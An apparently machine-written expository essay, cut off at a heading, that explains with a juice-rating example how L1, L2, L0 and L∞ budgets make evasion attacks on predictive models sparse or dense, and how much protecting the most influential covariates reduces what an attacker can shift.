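# Sparse and Dense Adversarial Perturbations under L1 and L2 Constraints, and Whether Protecting the Most Influential Covariates Defends a Predictor

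## What an attacker may change, and how the change is measured

In an evasion attack, someone alters the inputs to a trained predictive model to change its output in the way they want. For example, a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter, or a loan applicant overstates their income to a scoring system. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that the model learns from. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces the earliest known work on evasion to 1988. By 2004, researchers had shown that evasion worked against the linear classifiers in spam filters.

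Researchers usually cap the total size of an attacker's changes, and they can measure that size in several ways. Some measures tend to produce attacks that change a few inputs a lot, while others tend to produce small changes to almost every input. If an attack changes only a few inputs, a defender might stop it by guarding those inputs. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) suggested this defence in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* after an experiment with wine ratings.

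### A producer and a rating agency

Suppose a juice producer sends an agency a sheet with three measured properties of a new product: sugar content, acidity and clarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency has a predictor, a rule learned from past products that turns the sheet into an estimated market value. Each property on the sheet is a covariate, that is, one input variable of the predictor. (Computer scientists often write "feature" for the same thing.) The simplest predictor is linear. It multiplies each covariate by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

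$$\text{value} = 4 \times \text{sugar} + 2 \times \text{acidity} + 1 \times \text{clarity}.$$

The producer knows the true sheet $x$ but may declare a different sheet $x'$. The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$, which has one entry per covariate. If the producer overstates sugar by 0.3 and reports the rest honestly, then $\delta = (0.3, 0, 0)$.

Routine checks by the agency, the expense of actually altering the product, or the prospect of a fine may keep the producer from reporting whatever numbers they like. The standard model represents these limits by one number, the budget $\varepsilon$, and requires $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. Here $\delta$ is the list of changes, and the double bars denote a norm, a rule that assigns a size to such a list.

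### Four norms

The L0 norm counts the entries of $\delta$ that are not zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but everyone uses the name.) The other three are

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is their Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest single change. The table gives all four measures for a producer who falsifies only the sugar value and for one who spreads the falsification evenly over all the values on the sheet.

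| Norm | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 0.3 | √0.03 ≈ 0.173 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two lies have the same L1 size, so a producer with an L1 budget of 0.3 can tell either. Spreading the lie cuts its L2 size by more than 40 percent. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) also stresses, for images, that an L1 budget limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it.

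A perturbation that changes few covariates is sparse, and one that changes most or all of them is dense. L0 is a crude test of which is which, because a change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 0.3. Shirian and colleagues use a smoother measure, the effective support,

$$S_{\text{eff}}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2},$$

to which they add a tiny constant in the denominator for numerical safety. It comes to 1 for (0.3, 0, 0) and 3 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). For (0.298, 0.001, 0.001) it is about 1.01, although L0 is 3, and this agrees with what anyone would say on looking at the numbers: one covariate carries the attack.

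### What each norm assumes about cost

The choice of norm is an assumption about which changes are harder for the attacker to make. Under an L1 budget, every unit of change uses the same amount of the budget, whichever covariate the producer changes. If they have already overstated sugar by 0.2, overstating it by another 0.01 uses 0.01 of the budget, and so does a first change of 0.01 to acidity.

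Under L2, how much a further change adds to the squared length of the perturbation depends on how much the producer has already changed that covariate. Raising the misstatement of sugar from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.0041. A first change of 0.01 to acidity adds 0.0001, which is 41 times less. Small changes to untouched covariates therefore use very little of an L2 budget. On a longer sheet, an L2 budget of 0.3 lets the producer shift nine covariates by 0.1 each, for a total change of 0.9, while an L1 budget of 0.3 allows only three such shifts. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows a change of 0.3 to every covariate. An L0 budget of 1 allows one covariate to change by any amount.

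Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, match the norms to applications. A spammer wants to alter as few words as possible, which they model with L1. Someone tampering with an image may prefer to change many pixels slightly rather than a few conspicuously, which they model with L2. They describe L1 as depending on the number of modified features. This is exact for their spam data, where each covariate records whether a word is present, so every change has size 1 and L1 equals L0. For covariates like sugar content, L1 instead measures the total amount of change, so showing that an L1 limit leads to few changes takes a separate argument.

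Both norms are plausible for the juice producer. If they really add sugar to the juice, each gram costs the same, so L1 is a fair description. If they fear an inspector who notices large discrepancies but attributes small ones to measurement error, L2 is a better description.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that any of these norms suits tabular data. Norm budgets became standard through research on images, where a small norm stands for a change that people cannot see. Imperceptibility has little meaning for a bank transaction, where a change might be from \$200 to \$201 or from an Android phone to an iPhone. They propose replacing the norm with a function $c(x, x')$ that measures what a change costs the attacker in, say, dollars. Such a function can handle categories, make it more expensive to raise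 a covariate than to lower it, and add up the costs of several changes. The defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a system that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one who pays more. An L1 budget with a separate price for each covariate is already close to this proposal, at least for numerical covariates whose prices are the same in both directions.

A change of 0.1 is much larger for a covariate in kilograms than for one in grams, so the covariates need a common scale before anyone can add up their changes. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) therefore measure size on standardised covariates in *CaFA*. They also object that L2 and L∞ budgets may let an attacker change many covariates, while an L0 budget lets a few move arbitrarily far, and their own measure combines a standardised L∞ with L0. Of the nine earlier attacks on tabular data in their comparison,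 four use L0, two use L∞ or L2, two weight changes by feature importance and one uses monetary cost. L1 is not named for any of them, so there is less evidence about L1 attacks on tabular data than the norm's popularity elsewhere would suggest.

### Who supplies each number

How an attack spreads its changes across covariates matters to a defender because the attacker, who supplies only some of the data, can rarely change every covariate. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives the example of agencies that decide which households get homeless services first. They rely on what people report about themselves, such as past drug use, and on government records of welfare or child-support payments. An applicant can misreport past drug use but can't change the welfare record.

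*Protecting* a covariate, or hardening it, means making it impossible or costlier for the attacker to alter. The juice agency could buy a bottle and measure the sugar itself, or it could audit a fraction of the sheets and fine producers whose numbers do not match. Either way, the predictor keeps using the covariate. The alternative is to give an easily faked covariate less weight or drop it, which hurts honest people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) describes a lender who scores applicants on income, a credential and a self-reported figure for assets. Applicants can inflate their income and easily misreport their assets, but they cannot forge the credential. The asset figure is informative about honest applicants, so a lender who discards it loses information that would have helped them.

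An attacker may also have only partial control over the features. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, ask anyone who models an attacker to state which features that attacker can manipulate and to what extent, and they note that it may not be possible to change correlated features independently. In network traffic, for example, some covariates are exact functions of others, since the number of packets constrains the bytes per packet, and an attack that ignores this describes traffic that no one could send (*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2026). An attacker may also be able to change a feature in only one direction. Demontis and colleagues study malicious PDF files in which the attacker can easily add keywords but cannot remove them without risking the file's function, so their simulated attacker may only raise the keyword counts.

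Experiments differ in which features they let an attacker change. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) use loans from the platform Lending Club and attack only features that an applicant could alter. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker change every feature and lists this among its limitations. An attack on all covariates may show that a predictor is fragile, but it is much weaker evidence of what a real applicant could do.

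If the producer falsifies only the sugar figure, one laboratory test corrects it, but if the producer makes small false changes to eleven covariates, the agency would have to test nearly all of them.

### Influence is not predictive value

The agency needs to rank the covariates to decide which to protect, and people easily confuse two possible rankings. One is by influence, which is how far the prediction moves per unit change in a covariate when the others are held fixed. In a linear predictor, a covariate's influence is its absolute weight, so sugar has influence 4 and clarity has influence 1. The perturbation (0.3, 0, 0) raises the predicted value by 1.2, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) raises it by 0.7. In a neural network, a covariate's influence depends on the product's starting values, so it may be large for one juice and close to zero for another.

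A covariate's predictive value is how much less accurate the agency's estimates would be on honest sheets without it. If the covariates are independent and share a scale on which each varies equally, a linear predictor ranks them the same way by predictive value as by the size of their weights. Otherwise the two rankings can differ. If almost every juice has the same clarity and the rare cloudy one sells for much less, a predictor could put a large weight on clarity even though clarity seldom helps to tell two juices apart. Dropping clarity would then barely reduce the agency's accuracy, but a producer of cloudy juice who is free to report any clarity value gets the full benefit of the weight. Correlation can also make the rankings differ, since two covariates that rise and fall together can each have a large weight even though the predictor would lose little accuracy without one of them.

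Arce and colleagues rank covariates by predictive power when they limit what an attacker knows, but refer to influence on the prediction when they propose what to protect. Influence is the relevant measure for protection because the attacker gains by moving the prediction, whether or not it was accurate.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the predictor, including its training data and structure. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, but may be able to submit sheets and see the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything between the two, such as an attacker who knows the type of model but not its weights. Partial knowledge can still be dangerous, because the attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real predictor.

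What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. A producer may know the exact weight on acidity but be unable to change the figure, because the agency measures acidity. Another may be free to change every line of the sheet but have to guess which lines affect the prediction. Arce and colleagues study an attacker who knows only seven of eleven covariates. This limits knowledge rather than control, so a good result for the defender would not show that protecting the other four works.

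A fair test of protection also needs an adaptive attacker, who knows which covariates the agency has protected and replans the attack around them. NIST notes that researchers have a history of publishing defences after testing them on weak attackers, only for stronger attackers to break them later. Biggio and colleagues advise designers not to rely on keeping important details secret.

Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to push the prediction as far as it will go. The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' model does this, looking for the version of a spam email that the filter would pass with the greatest confidence. Others want to steer the prediction to a chosen value $G^*$, perhaps because a juice valued at ten times its rivals would invite questions. For a predictor $f$ the two problems are

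$$\text{push:}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} f(x+\delta), \qquad\qquad \text{steer:}\ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left| f(x+\delta) - G^* \right|.$$

If a steering attacker's target is above the honest value and out of reach within the budget, the attacker does best by pushing, so steering and pushing have the same solution. For a linear predictor, the largest change a budget allows is the budget times a matching norm of the weights, called the dual norm. If the target is within reach, the budget no longer determines the shape of the attack. Suppose the juice producer has an L1 budget of 0.3 and wants to raise the estimate by exactly 0.4. The changes (0.1, 0, 0), (0, 0.2, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.1) all do this within the budget, and which one the producer finds depends on how they search. A sparse attack on an easy target is therefore weaker evidence about the norm than a sparse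 attack that uses the whole budget.

Before the agency in the example spends money on a laboratory, it needs to know when an attack is sparse, and whether protecting the most influential covariates would stop the producer or just lead it to alter other lines of the sheet.

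## Why an L1 budget gives sparse changes and an L2 budget dense ones

Suppose the juice agency adds a fourth covariate, colour, and refits its linear predictor. The weights are now $w = (3, 2, 1, 0.5)$ for sugar, acidity, clarity and colour. A producer with a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ wants to push the estimate as high as possible. For now, we ignore the ends of the 0-to-1 scales and let any covariate move by any amount.

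A perturbation $\delta$ moves the estimate by $w \cdot \delta = 3\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + \delta_3 + 0.5\delta_4$, regardless of the values on the honest sheet. The producer wants to make this sum as large as the budget allows.

### The largest shift for a given budget

Under an L1 budget,

$$w \cdot \delta \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \sum_i |\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_\infty .$$

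The second step replaces every weight with the largest one, so it holds with equality only if the producer changes no covariate with a smaller weight. The best attack therefore puts the whole budget on sugar, which raises the estimate by 3. Each unit of change moved from sugar to acidity would raise the estimate by 2 instead of 3.

Under an L∞ budget, each $|\delta_i|$ can independently be as large as $\varepsilon$. The producer therefore moves every covariate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives a shift of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w \cdot \delta \le \|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality only if $\delta$ is a positive multiple of $w$. The best attack is then $\delta = \varepsilon w / \|w\|_2$, which changes every covariate in proportion to its weight.

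All three bounds are cases of Hölder's inequality, $w \cdot \delta \le \|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Here $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm from the previous section.

| Budget of 1 in | Best perturbation | Shift | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| L2 | (0.795, 0.530, 0.265, 0.132) | √14.25 ≈ 3.77 | 2.96 |
| L∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6.5 | 4 |

A budget of 1 permits far more total change under L∞ than under L1, so the shifts can't be used to rank the three attackers. Comparing different shapes under the same norm is more informative. An L1 attacker who copies the L2 shape has to shrink it to (0.46, 0.31, 0.15, 0.08) and gets a shift of 2.19 instead of 3. An L2 attacker who changes only sugar gets a shift of 3 instead of 3.77, about a fifth less.

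Under L1, each equal addition of sugar uses the same amount of the budget, so sugar stays the best choice until the budget runs out. Under L2, each addition uses more than the last, so the producer does better to change other properties as well. At the L2 optimum, another 0.01 of sugar adds about six times as much to the squared length as another 0.01 of colour, and it also raises the estimate by six times as much, so the producer can't gain by shifting some of the change from one to the other.

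An L2 attack on a linear predictor has the same effective support as the weights, so it is dense only if the weights are. For weights of (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), its effective support is 1.2, barely more than an L1 attack's.

*Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) calls the effective support "numerical sparsity", and *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) places it in a family of counts that runs from L0 to $\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_\infty$. For the L2 attack in the table, L0 is 4, the effective support is 2.96 and the last ratio is 2.17, so the number of covariates counted in a dense attack depends on the measure used. All three counts equal 1 for the L1 attack.

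### Corners

With two covariates, the perturbations within an L1 budget fill a diamond with its corners on the axes, those within an L2 budget fill a disc, and those within an L∞ budget fill a square with its sides parallel to the axes. Perturbations that shift the estimate by the same amount lie on a line perpendicular to $w$. The best attack is where this line last touches the shape as it moves outward.

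The line leaves the diamond at a corner, where only one covariate changes, unless the two weights are equal in size. In that case the line is parallel to one side of the diamond, and every point on that side is equally good. The line leaves the disc at the point in the direction of $w$, where both covariates change unless one weight is zero. It leaves the square at a corner, where both covariates change by the full $\varepsilon$.

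With eleven covariates the L1 shape has 22 corners, one for raising and one for lowering each covariate. The L∞ shape has 2,048.

### Bayesian linear regression

A Bayesian linear regression treats the weights as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution over them and updates it with the training data. Arce and colleagues work with a standard prior (the normal-inverse-gamma) for which the update has an exact formula. If $X$ holds the training covariates, $y$ the outcomes, $\mu_0$ the prior mean of the weights and $\Lambda_0$ the matrix that sets how tightly the prior holds them there, the posterior mean of the weights is

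$$\mu_n = (\Lambda_0 + X^\top X)^{-1}(\Lambda_0\mu_0 + X^\top y).$$

The posterior predictive distribution is the model's distribution for the outcome after averaging over uncertainty about the weights. Its mean is $\mu_n \cdot x$, so an attacker who targets only this mean is attacking a linear predictor with weights $\mu_n$. Uncertainty about the weights widens the distribution but does not change the best attack on the mean.

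Let the attacker want a mean of $y^*$, and let $\alpha = y^* - \mu_n \cdot x$ be the shift this requires. Arce and colleagues derive the solutions for L2 and L∞. Whether the target is within reach depends on the dual norm:

| Budget | Target within reach if | Attack if within reach | Attack if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | $\lvert\alpha\rvert \le \varepsilon\lVert\mu_n\rVert_2$ | $\alpha\,\mu_n/\lVert\mu_n\rVert_2^2$ | $\mathrm{sgn}(\alpha)\,\varepsilon\,\mu_n/\lVert\mu_n\rVert_2$ |
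| L∞ | $\lvert\alpha\rvert \le \varepsilon\lVert\mu_n\rVert_1$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_n)/\lVert\mu_n\rVert_1$ | $\mathrm{sgn}(\alpha)\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_n)$ |
| L1 | $\lvert\alpha\rvert \le \varepsilon\lVert\mu_n\rVert_\infty$ | $(\alpha/\mu_{n,j})\,e_j$ | $\mathrm{sgn}(\alpha)\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_{n,j})\,e_j$ |

The same argument gives the L1 row. Let $j$ be the covariate with the largest absolute posterior mean weight, and let $e_j$ be the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. No perturbation of L1 size $\varepsilon$ can shift the mean by more than $\varepsilon|\mu_{n,j}|$. If $|\alpha|$ is no larger than that, the perturbation $(\alpha/\mu_{n,j})e_j$, which changes only covariate $j$, hits the target exactly, and no perturbation of smaller L1 size does. If $|\alpha|$ is larger, the attacker uses the whole budget on covariate $j$ and still falls short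 of the target.

With $\mu_n = (3, 2, 1, 0.5)$ and a required shift of 1.5, the L1 formula gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0). The L2 formula gives (0.316, 0.211, 0.105, 0.053), and the L∞ formula changes every covariate by 0.231. Each is the smallest perturbation in its norm that reaches the target, but an attacker with a budget of 1 can choose many others.

Arce and colleagues illustrate the L2 case with simulated data in which two covariates have true weights of −1 and 2. They plot each attack as an arrow from the original covariates to the altered ones. All the arrows are parallel to $\mu_n$, so the attacker changes both covariates in the same ratio from every starting point. By the formula, an L2 budget of 0.2 can move the mean by only about 0.45 when the weights are near −1 and 2, but they describe a move from −0.5 to 1.9. The budget in that plot may be on a different scale.

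Some attackers want to change the model's uncertainty instead of its mean. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, the predictive variance at $x'$ is $x'^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x' + \sigma^2$, where $\Lambda_n^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the weights. This function is convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, so it always reaches its maximum over the L1 shape at a corner. An L1 attacker can therefore also maximize the agency's uncertainty by changing one covariate. Which one depends on the starting sheet and need not be the one with the largest weight. Steering the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen one is harder. Arce and colleagues note that the objective for this attack is generally not convex, so its optimum need not be at a corner.

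### Predictors that are not linear

For a smooth non-linear predictor $f$, a small perturbation gives

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the prediction changes with each covariate at the honest sheet. The gradient takes the place of $w$, and everything above carries over approximately. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the corresponding result for a classifier's loss, a measure of its error: to first order, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient. The paper also reports that such first-order predictions came close to its experimental results.

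Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) treats each unit as a switch. Within a small region where no switch flips, the network is exactly a linear function of its inputs. A perturbation large enough to flip some switches adds a second term that the linear analysis leaves out.

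This approximation tends to be less accurate for L1 attacks than for the others, because L1 attacks concentrate the change on a few pixels. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives typical budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ on small images with pixel values from 0 to 1. With these budgets, an L∞ attacker can change each pixel by at most about 3 percent of its range, while an L1 attacker can turn a black pixel white. The gradient at black may be a poor guide to the predictor's output at white.

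Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a network for which the gradient was a very poor guide. They had trained the network to resist L∞ attacks on handwritten digits, and its first layer had learned thresholds that removed small changes to black pixels. The gradient for those pixels was zero, so a defender who ranked covariates by gradient would have judged them harmless, but a large enough change would cross the threshold and affect the output. The network did well against L1 and L2 attacks that followed the gradient, but attacks that did not use gradients succeeded.

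Curvature can also make the best L1 attack change more than one covariate. Suppose each extra unit of sugar adds less than the last, so that raising sugar by $s$ and acidity by $a$ raises the estimate by $3s - 2s^2 + 2a$. At the honest sheet the gradient is (3, 2), so sugar has the larger initial effect. But putting the whole budget of 1 on sugar raises the estimate by only 1, while putting it all on acidity raises it by 2. The producer does best with 0.25 on sugar and 0.75 on acidity, where both covariates have a marginal return of 2 and the estimate rises by 2.125.

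### How a search arrives at zeros

Because the gradient changes as the input changes, attackers usually take small steps along it. If a step takes the perturbation outside the budget, they project it, meaning they replace it with the nearest perturbation within the budget. The algorithm of Arce and colleagues does this with gradients estimated by sampling from the Bayesian model.

Projection onto an L2 budget multiplies every entry by the same factor, so an entry that was not zero stays that way. Projection onto an L1 budget subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the size of every entry and sets to zero any entry smaller than $\lambda$:

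$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sgn}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i| - \lambda,\; 0),$$

where $v$ is the perturbation before projection. This is soft thresholding. To see why the amount is the same for all, note that the projection minimises the squared distance to $v$ while cutting the sum of the absolute values to $\varepsilon$. If it cut one entry by more than another, evening out the two cuts would leave the sum unchanged and reduce the squared distance. An entry smaller than $\lambda$ cannot shrink by the full amount, so it stops at zero.

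In *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008) find $\lambda$ by sorting the entries by absolute value. If $\rho$ entries stay nonzero, then $\lambda$ is the sum of the $\rho$ largest absolute values minus $\varepsilon$, all divided by $\rho$. They choose the largest $\rho$ for which the smallest of these absolute values still exceeds $\lambda$.

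In the table, a producer with weights (3, 2, 1, 0.5) and an L1 budget of 1 starts from the honest sheet and adds 0.2 times the gradient at each step.

| Step | Before projection | λ | After projection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.075 | (0.525, 0.325, 0.125, 0.025) | 2.36 |
| 2 | (1.125, 0.725, 0.325, 0.125) | 0.425 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | 2.70 |
| 3 | (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) | 2.80 |
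| 4 | (1.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 2.90 |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.00 |

A producer who stopped after one step would submit an L1 attack that changes all four covariates. The search is much slower when two weights are nearly equal. If the weight on acidity were 2.99 instead of 2, each late step would move only 0.001 of the budget from acidity to sugar, and the attack would still change both covariates after hundreds of steps.

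Designers of L1 attacks on images often deliberately change many covariates at once. The steepest step under L1 alters a single covariate, which Tramèr and Boneh found very inefficient. Their attack, SLIDE, instead updates every covariate whose gradient is above a chosen percentile. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) updates a number of covariates drawn at random from a range. Croce and Hein start by updating a fifth of the covariates and reduce that share as the search continues. The number of covariates that a published L1 attack changes therefore depends partly on its search settings.

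### Limited ranges and easy targets

Suppose the scales have ends again and the honest sheet is (0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2), so the producer can raise sugar by at most 0.4, acidity by 0.3, clarity by 0.5 and colour by 0.8. With an L1 budget of 1, they raise sugar and then acidity to their limits and put the remaining 0.3 on clarity. The perturbation is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and the shift is 2.1. Its effective support is 2.94, almost the same as that of the unrestricted L2 attack.

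Croce and Hein prove that the general solution for a linear predictor is to move covariates to their limits in order of absolute weight, largest first, until the budget runs out. Only the last covariate changed may stop short of its limit. They also calculate that, when the starting values are random and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected number of changed covariates is slightly more than $2\varepsilon$ for realistic budgets, because each covariate has room for a change of about one half on average. A budget of 12 therefore changes about 25 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image. That is sparse, but an applicant with eleven covariates and a budget of 3 could alter more than half of them.

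An attack also has to satisfy the L1 budget and the allowed range together. Croce and Hein show that earlier attacks, which projected onto the L1 budget and then clipped the result to the range, could leave part of the budget unused. In the second row of the last table, soft thresholding gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), and clipping sugar to its limit of 0.4 leaves 0.3 of the budget unused. The exact projection uses a smaller $\lambda$ of 0.075 and gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.05), which uses the whole budget and changes all four covariates.

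Even without range limits, an L1 attack can be dense if the required shift is small. Suppose the producer needs a shift of 1.5 and follows the gradient in small steps. For a linear predictor, every step points along $w$, so the producer arrives at (0.316, 0.211, 0.105, 0.053). The L1 size of this perturbation is 0.68, which is within the budget, so the projection never changes it and the L1 attack is identical to the L2 one. The same holds for any required shift up to 2.19. This kind of search can produce zeros only if the producer reaches the budget limit before reaching the target.

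### Units and prices

If the agency starts recording colour in units ten times as large, every colour figure falls to a tenth of what it was, and the weight on colour must rise from 0.5 to 5 to give honest producers the same estimates as before. The best L1 attack with a budget of 1 then changes colour instead of sugar, and it shifts the estimate by 5.

Suppose the budget multiplies the size of the change to each covariate $i$ by a positive factor $a_i$. Under L1, the limit is $\sum_i a_i|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Each unit of budget used on covariate $i$ moves the estimate by $|w_i|/a_i$, so the attack falls on the covariate with the largest ratio. Under L2, the limit is $\sum_i a_i^2\delta_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, and the best change to each covariate is proportional to $w_i/a_i^2$. Changing the factors can therefore move the whole L1 attack from one covariate to another, while the L2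 attack still changes every covariate with a non-zero weight, but in different proportions.

Standardising the covariates, a common step before an experiment, amounts to dividing each change by the covariate's standard deviation before counting it against the budget. The L1 attack then picks the covariate with the largest product of weight and standard deviation. If sugar has a weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and acidity has a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the products are 0.15 and 0.4, so the attack changes acidity although sugar has the larger weight. This is a sensible model of a producer who fears that an inspector will notice unusual values, but a poor model of one who pays for sugar by the gram. A defender who protects the covariate that a standardised L1 attack changes may therefore be protecting the wrong one.

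### L1 is not a limit on the number of changes

The L1 shape is the smallest convex set that contains every change of size up to $\varepsilon$ to a single covariate, so an L1 budget allows exactly those changes and their mixtures. With a linear predictor, the shift from a mixture is a weighted average of the shifts from the changes in it, so no mixture does better than the best single change. A mixture can do better when the predictor is curved, as in the earlier example where extra sugar added less and less value.

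An L0 budget does not limit the size of each change, so an attacker who may change one covariate of a linear predictor with unlimited ranges can move the estimate as far as they like. With limited ranges, they pick the covariates with the largest product of absolute weight and remaining room. Suppose sugar is at 0.9, acidity at 0.3 and clarity at 0.5. An L0 attacker with one change raises acidity to 1, which shifts the estimate by 1.4, because raising sugar to 1 would shift it by only 0.3. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1 raises sugar to its limit first, then acidity, and spends the last 0.2 on clarity. A defender would therefore rank the covariates to protect differently for each attacker.

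L0 attacks are also harder to compute. The average of two perturbations that each change one covariate may change two, so the permitted set is not convex and ordinary projected gradient steps tend to get stuck. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) splits the perturbation into a list of sizes and a mask of zeros and ones that selects the covariates. It updates the two separately and resets the mask at random if the mask stays the same for several rounds without success.

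Zhong and Liu study L0 because they doubt that an L1 constraint keeps attacks sparse. They note that L1 attacks on images are usually sparse, but cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which a stronger set of L1 attacks fooled networks with non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE had missed. Testing mainly sparse changes can therefore overstate how well a predictor withstands L1 attacks.

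## What protecting the most influential covariates leaves the attacker

Suppose the juice agency starts buying a bottle of every new product and measuring the sugar itself. The producer can no longer falsify the sugar line of the sheet, but can still falsify the other three with the same budget.

### The residual shift

Let $P$ be the set of protected covariates and $U$ the set of unprotected ones. Protection forces $\delta_i = 0$ for every covariate in $P$, so the producer faces the same problem as before on a shorter sheet. The largest shift still open to them, the residual shift, is

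$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\delta_P = 0} w \cdot \delta \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|w_U\|_q ,$$

where $w_U$ lists the unprotected weights and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm as before.

If the agency can protect only $k$ covariates, it should choose the $k$ with the largest absolute weights, whichever of these norms limits the producer. Any other choice protects some covariate while leaving one with a larger absolute weight unprotected. Swapping the two reduces the absolute value of one entry of $w_U$ and leaves the others unchanged, which can't raise any of the dual norms. Repeated swaps lead to the $k$ largest absolute weights. The proof assumes a linear predictor, norms that count equal changes to any covariate equally, and no limits on the covariates' range.

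How much the agency gains depends on how quickly the weights decrease from largest to smallest. The table shows the share of the original shift that remains after the agency freezes one covariate with the largest weight.

| Weights | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0.5 | 67% | 61% | 54% |
| Ten equal weights | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| One weight of 1, a hundred of 0.1 | 10% | 71% | 91% |

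With a budget of 1, protecting the most influential covariate in the juice sheet reduces the L1 shift from 3 to 2, the L2 shift from √14.25 to √5.25, and the L∞ shift from 6.5 to 3.5. If there are ten covariates with equal weights, an L1 attacker who loses one can use another to produce the same shift.

The defence looks best in the last row, but the choice of norm also matters most there. Once the covariate with weight 1 is protected, the largest weight an L1 attacker can use is 0.1. But the hundred small weights have a Euclidean length of 1, equal to the large weight, and a sum of 10. An agency that tests its defence on L1 attacks would expect to remove 90 percent of the shift. Against a producer who spreads small lies over the whole sheet, it would remove 29 percent if the L2 norm of the lies is limited, or 9 percent if each lie is limited separately.

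Spreading weight evenly across covariates can make a predictor harder to attack when none of them is protected. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes this for spam filters whose covariates record the presence of words. Changing a word shifts the filter's score by at most that word's weight, so a spammer has to change more words when the weights are even. But even weights also make protecting any single word almost useless.

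Some attackers only want the prediction to be wrong, in either direction. For normally distributed data, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give the mean squared error under such an attack as

$$E + \varepsilon^2 D^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon D\sqrt{E},$$

where $E$ is the mean squared error on honest data and $D$ is the dual norm of the weights. Protection replaces $D$ with the dual norm of the unprotected weights. If $E = 1$ and the attacker has an L1 budget of 1, freezing sugar lowers the error from 14.8 to 8.2. $E$ itself does not change, because the predictor still receives a true sugar value. If the agency dropped sugar from the predictor, $D$ would fall but $E$ would rise.

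A steering attacker may still reach its target. Suppose the producer needs a shift of 1.5 and has an L1 budget of 1. Before the agency tests for sugar, the producer can get this shift by overstating sugar by 0.5. Once the agency tests for sugar, the producer can overstate acidity by 0.75 instead. If the agency also freezes acidity, the largest possible shift falls to 1, which is too small.

### Running the attack again

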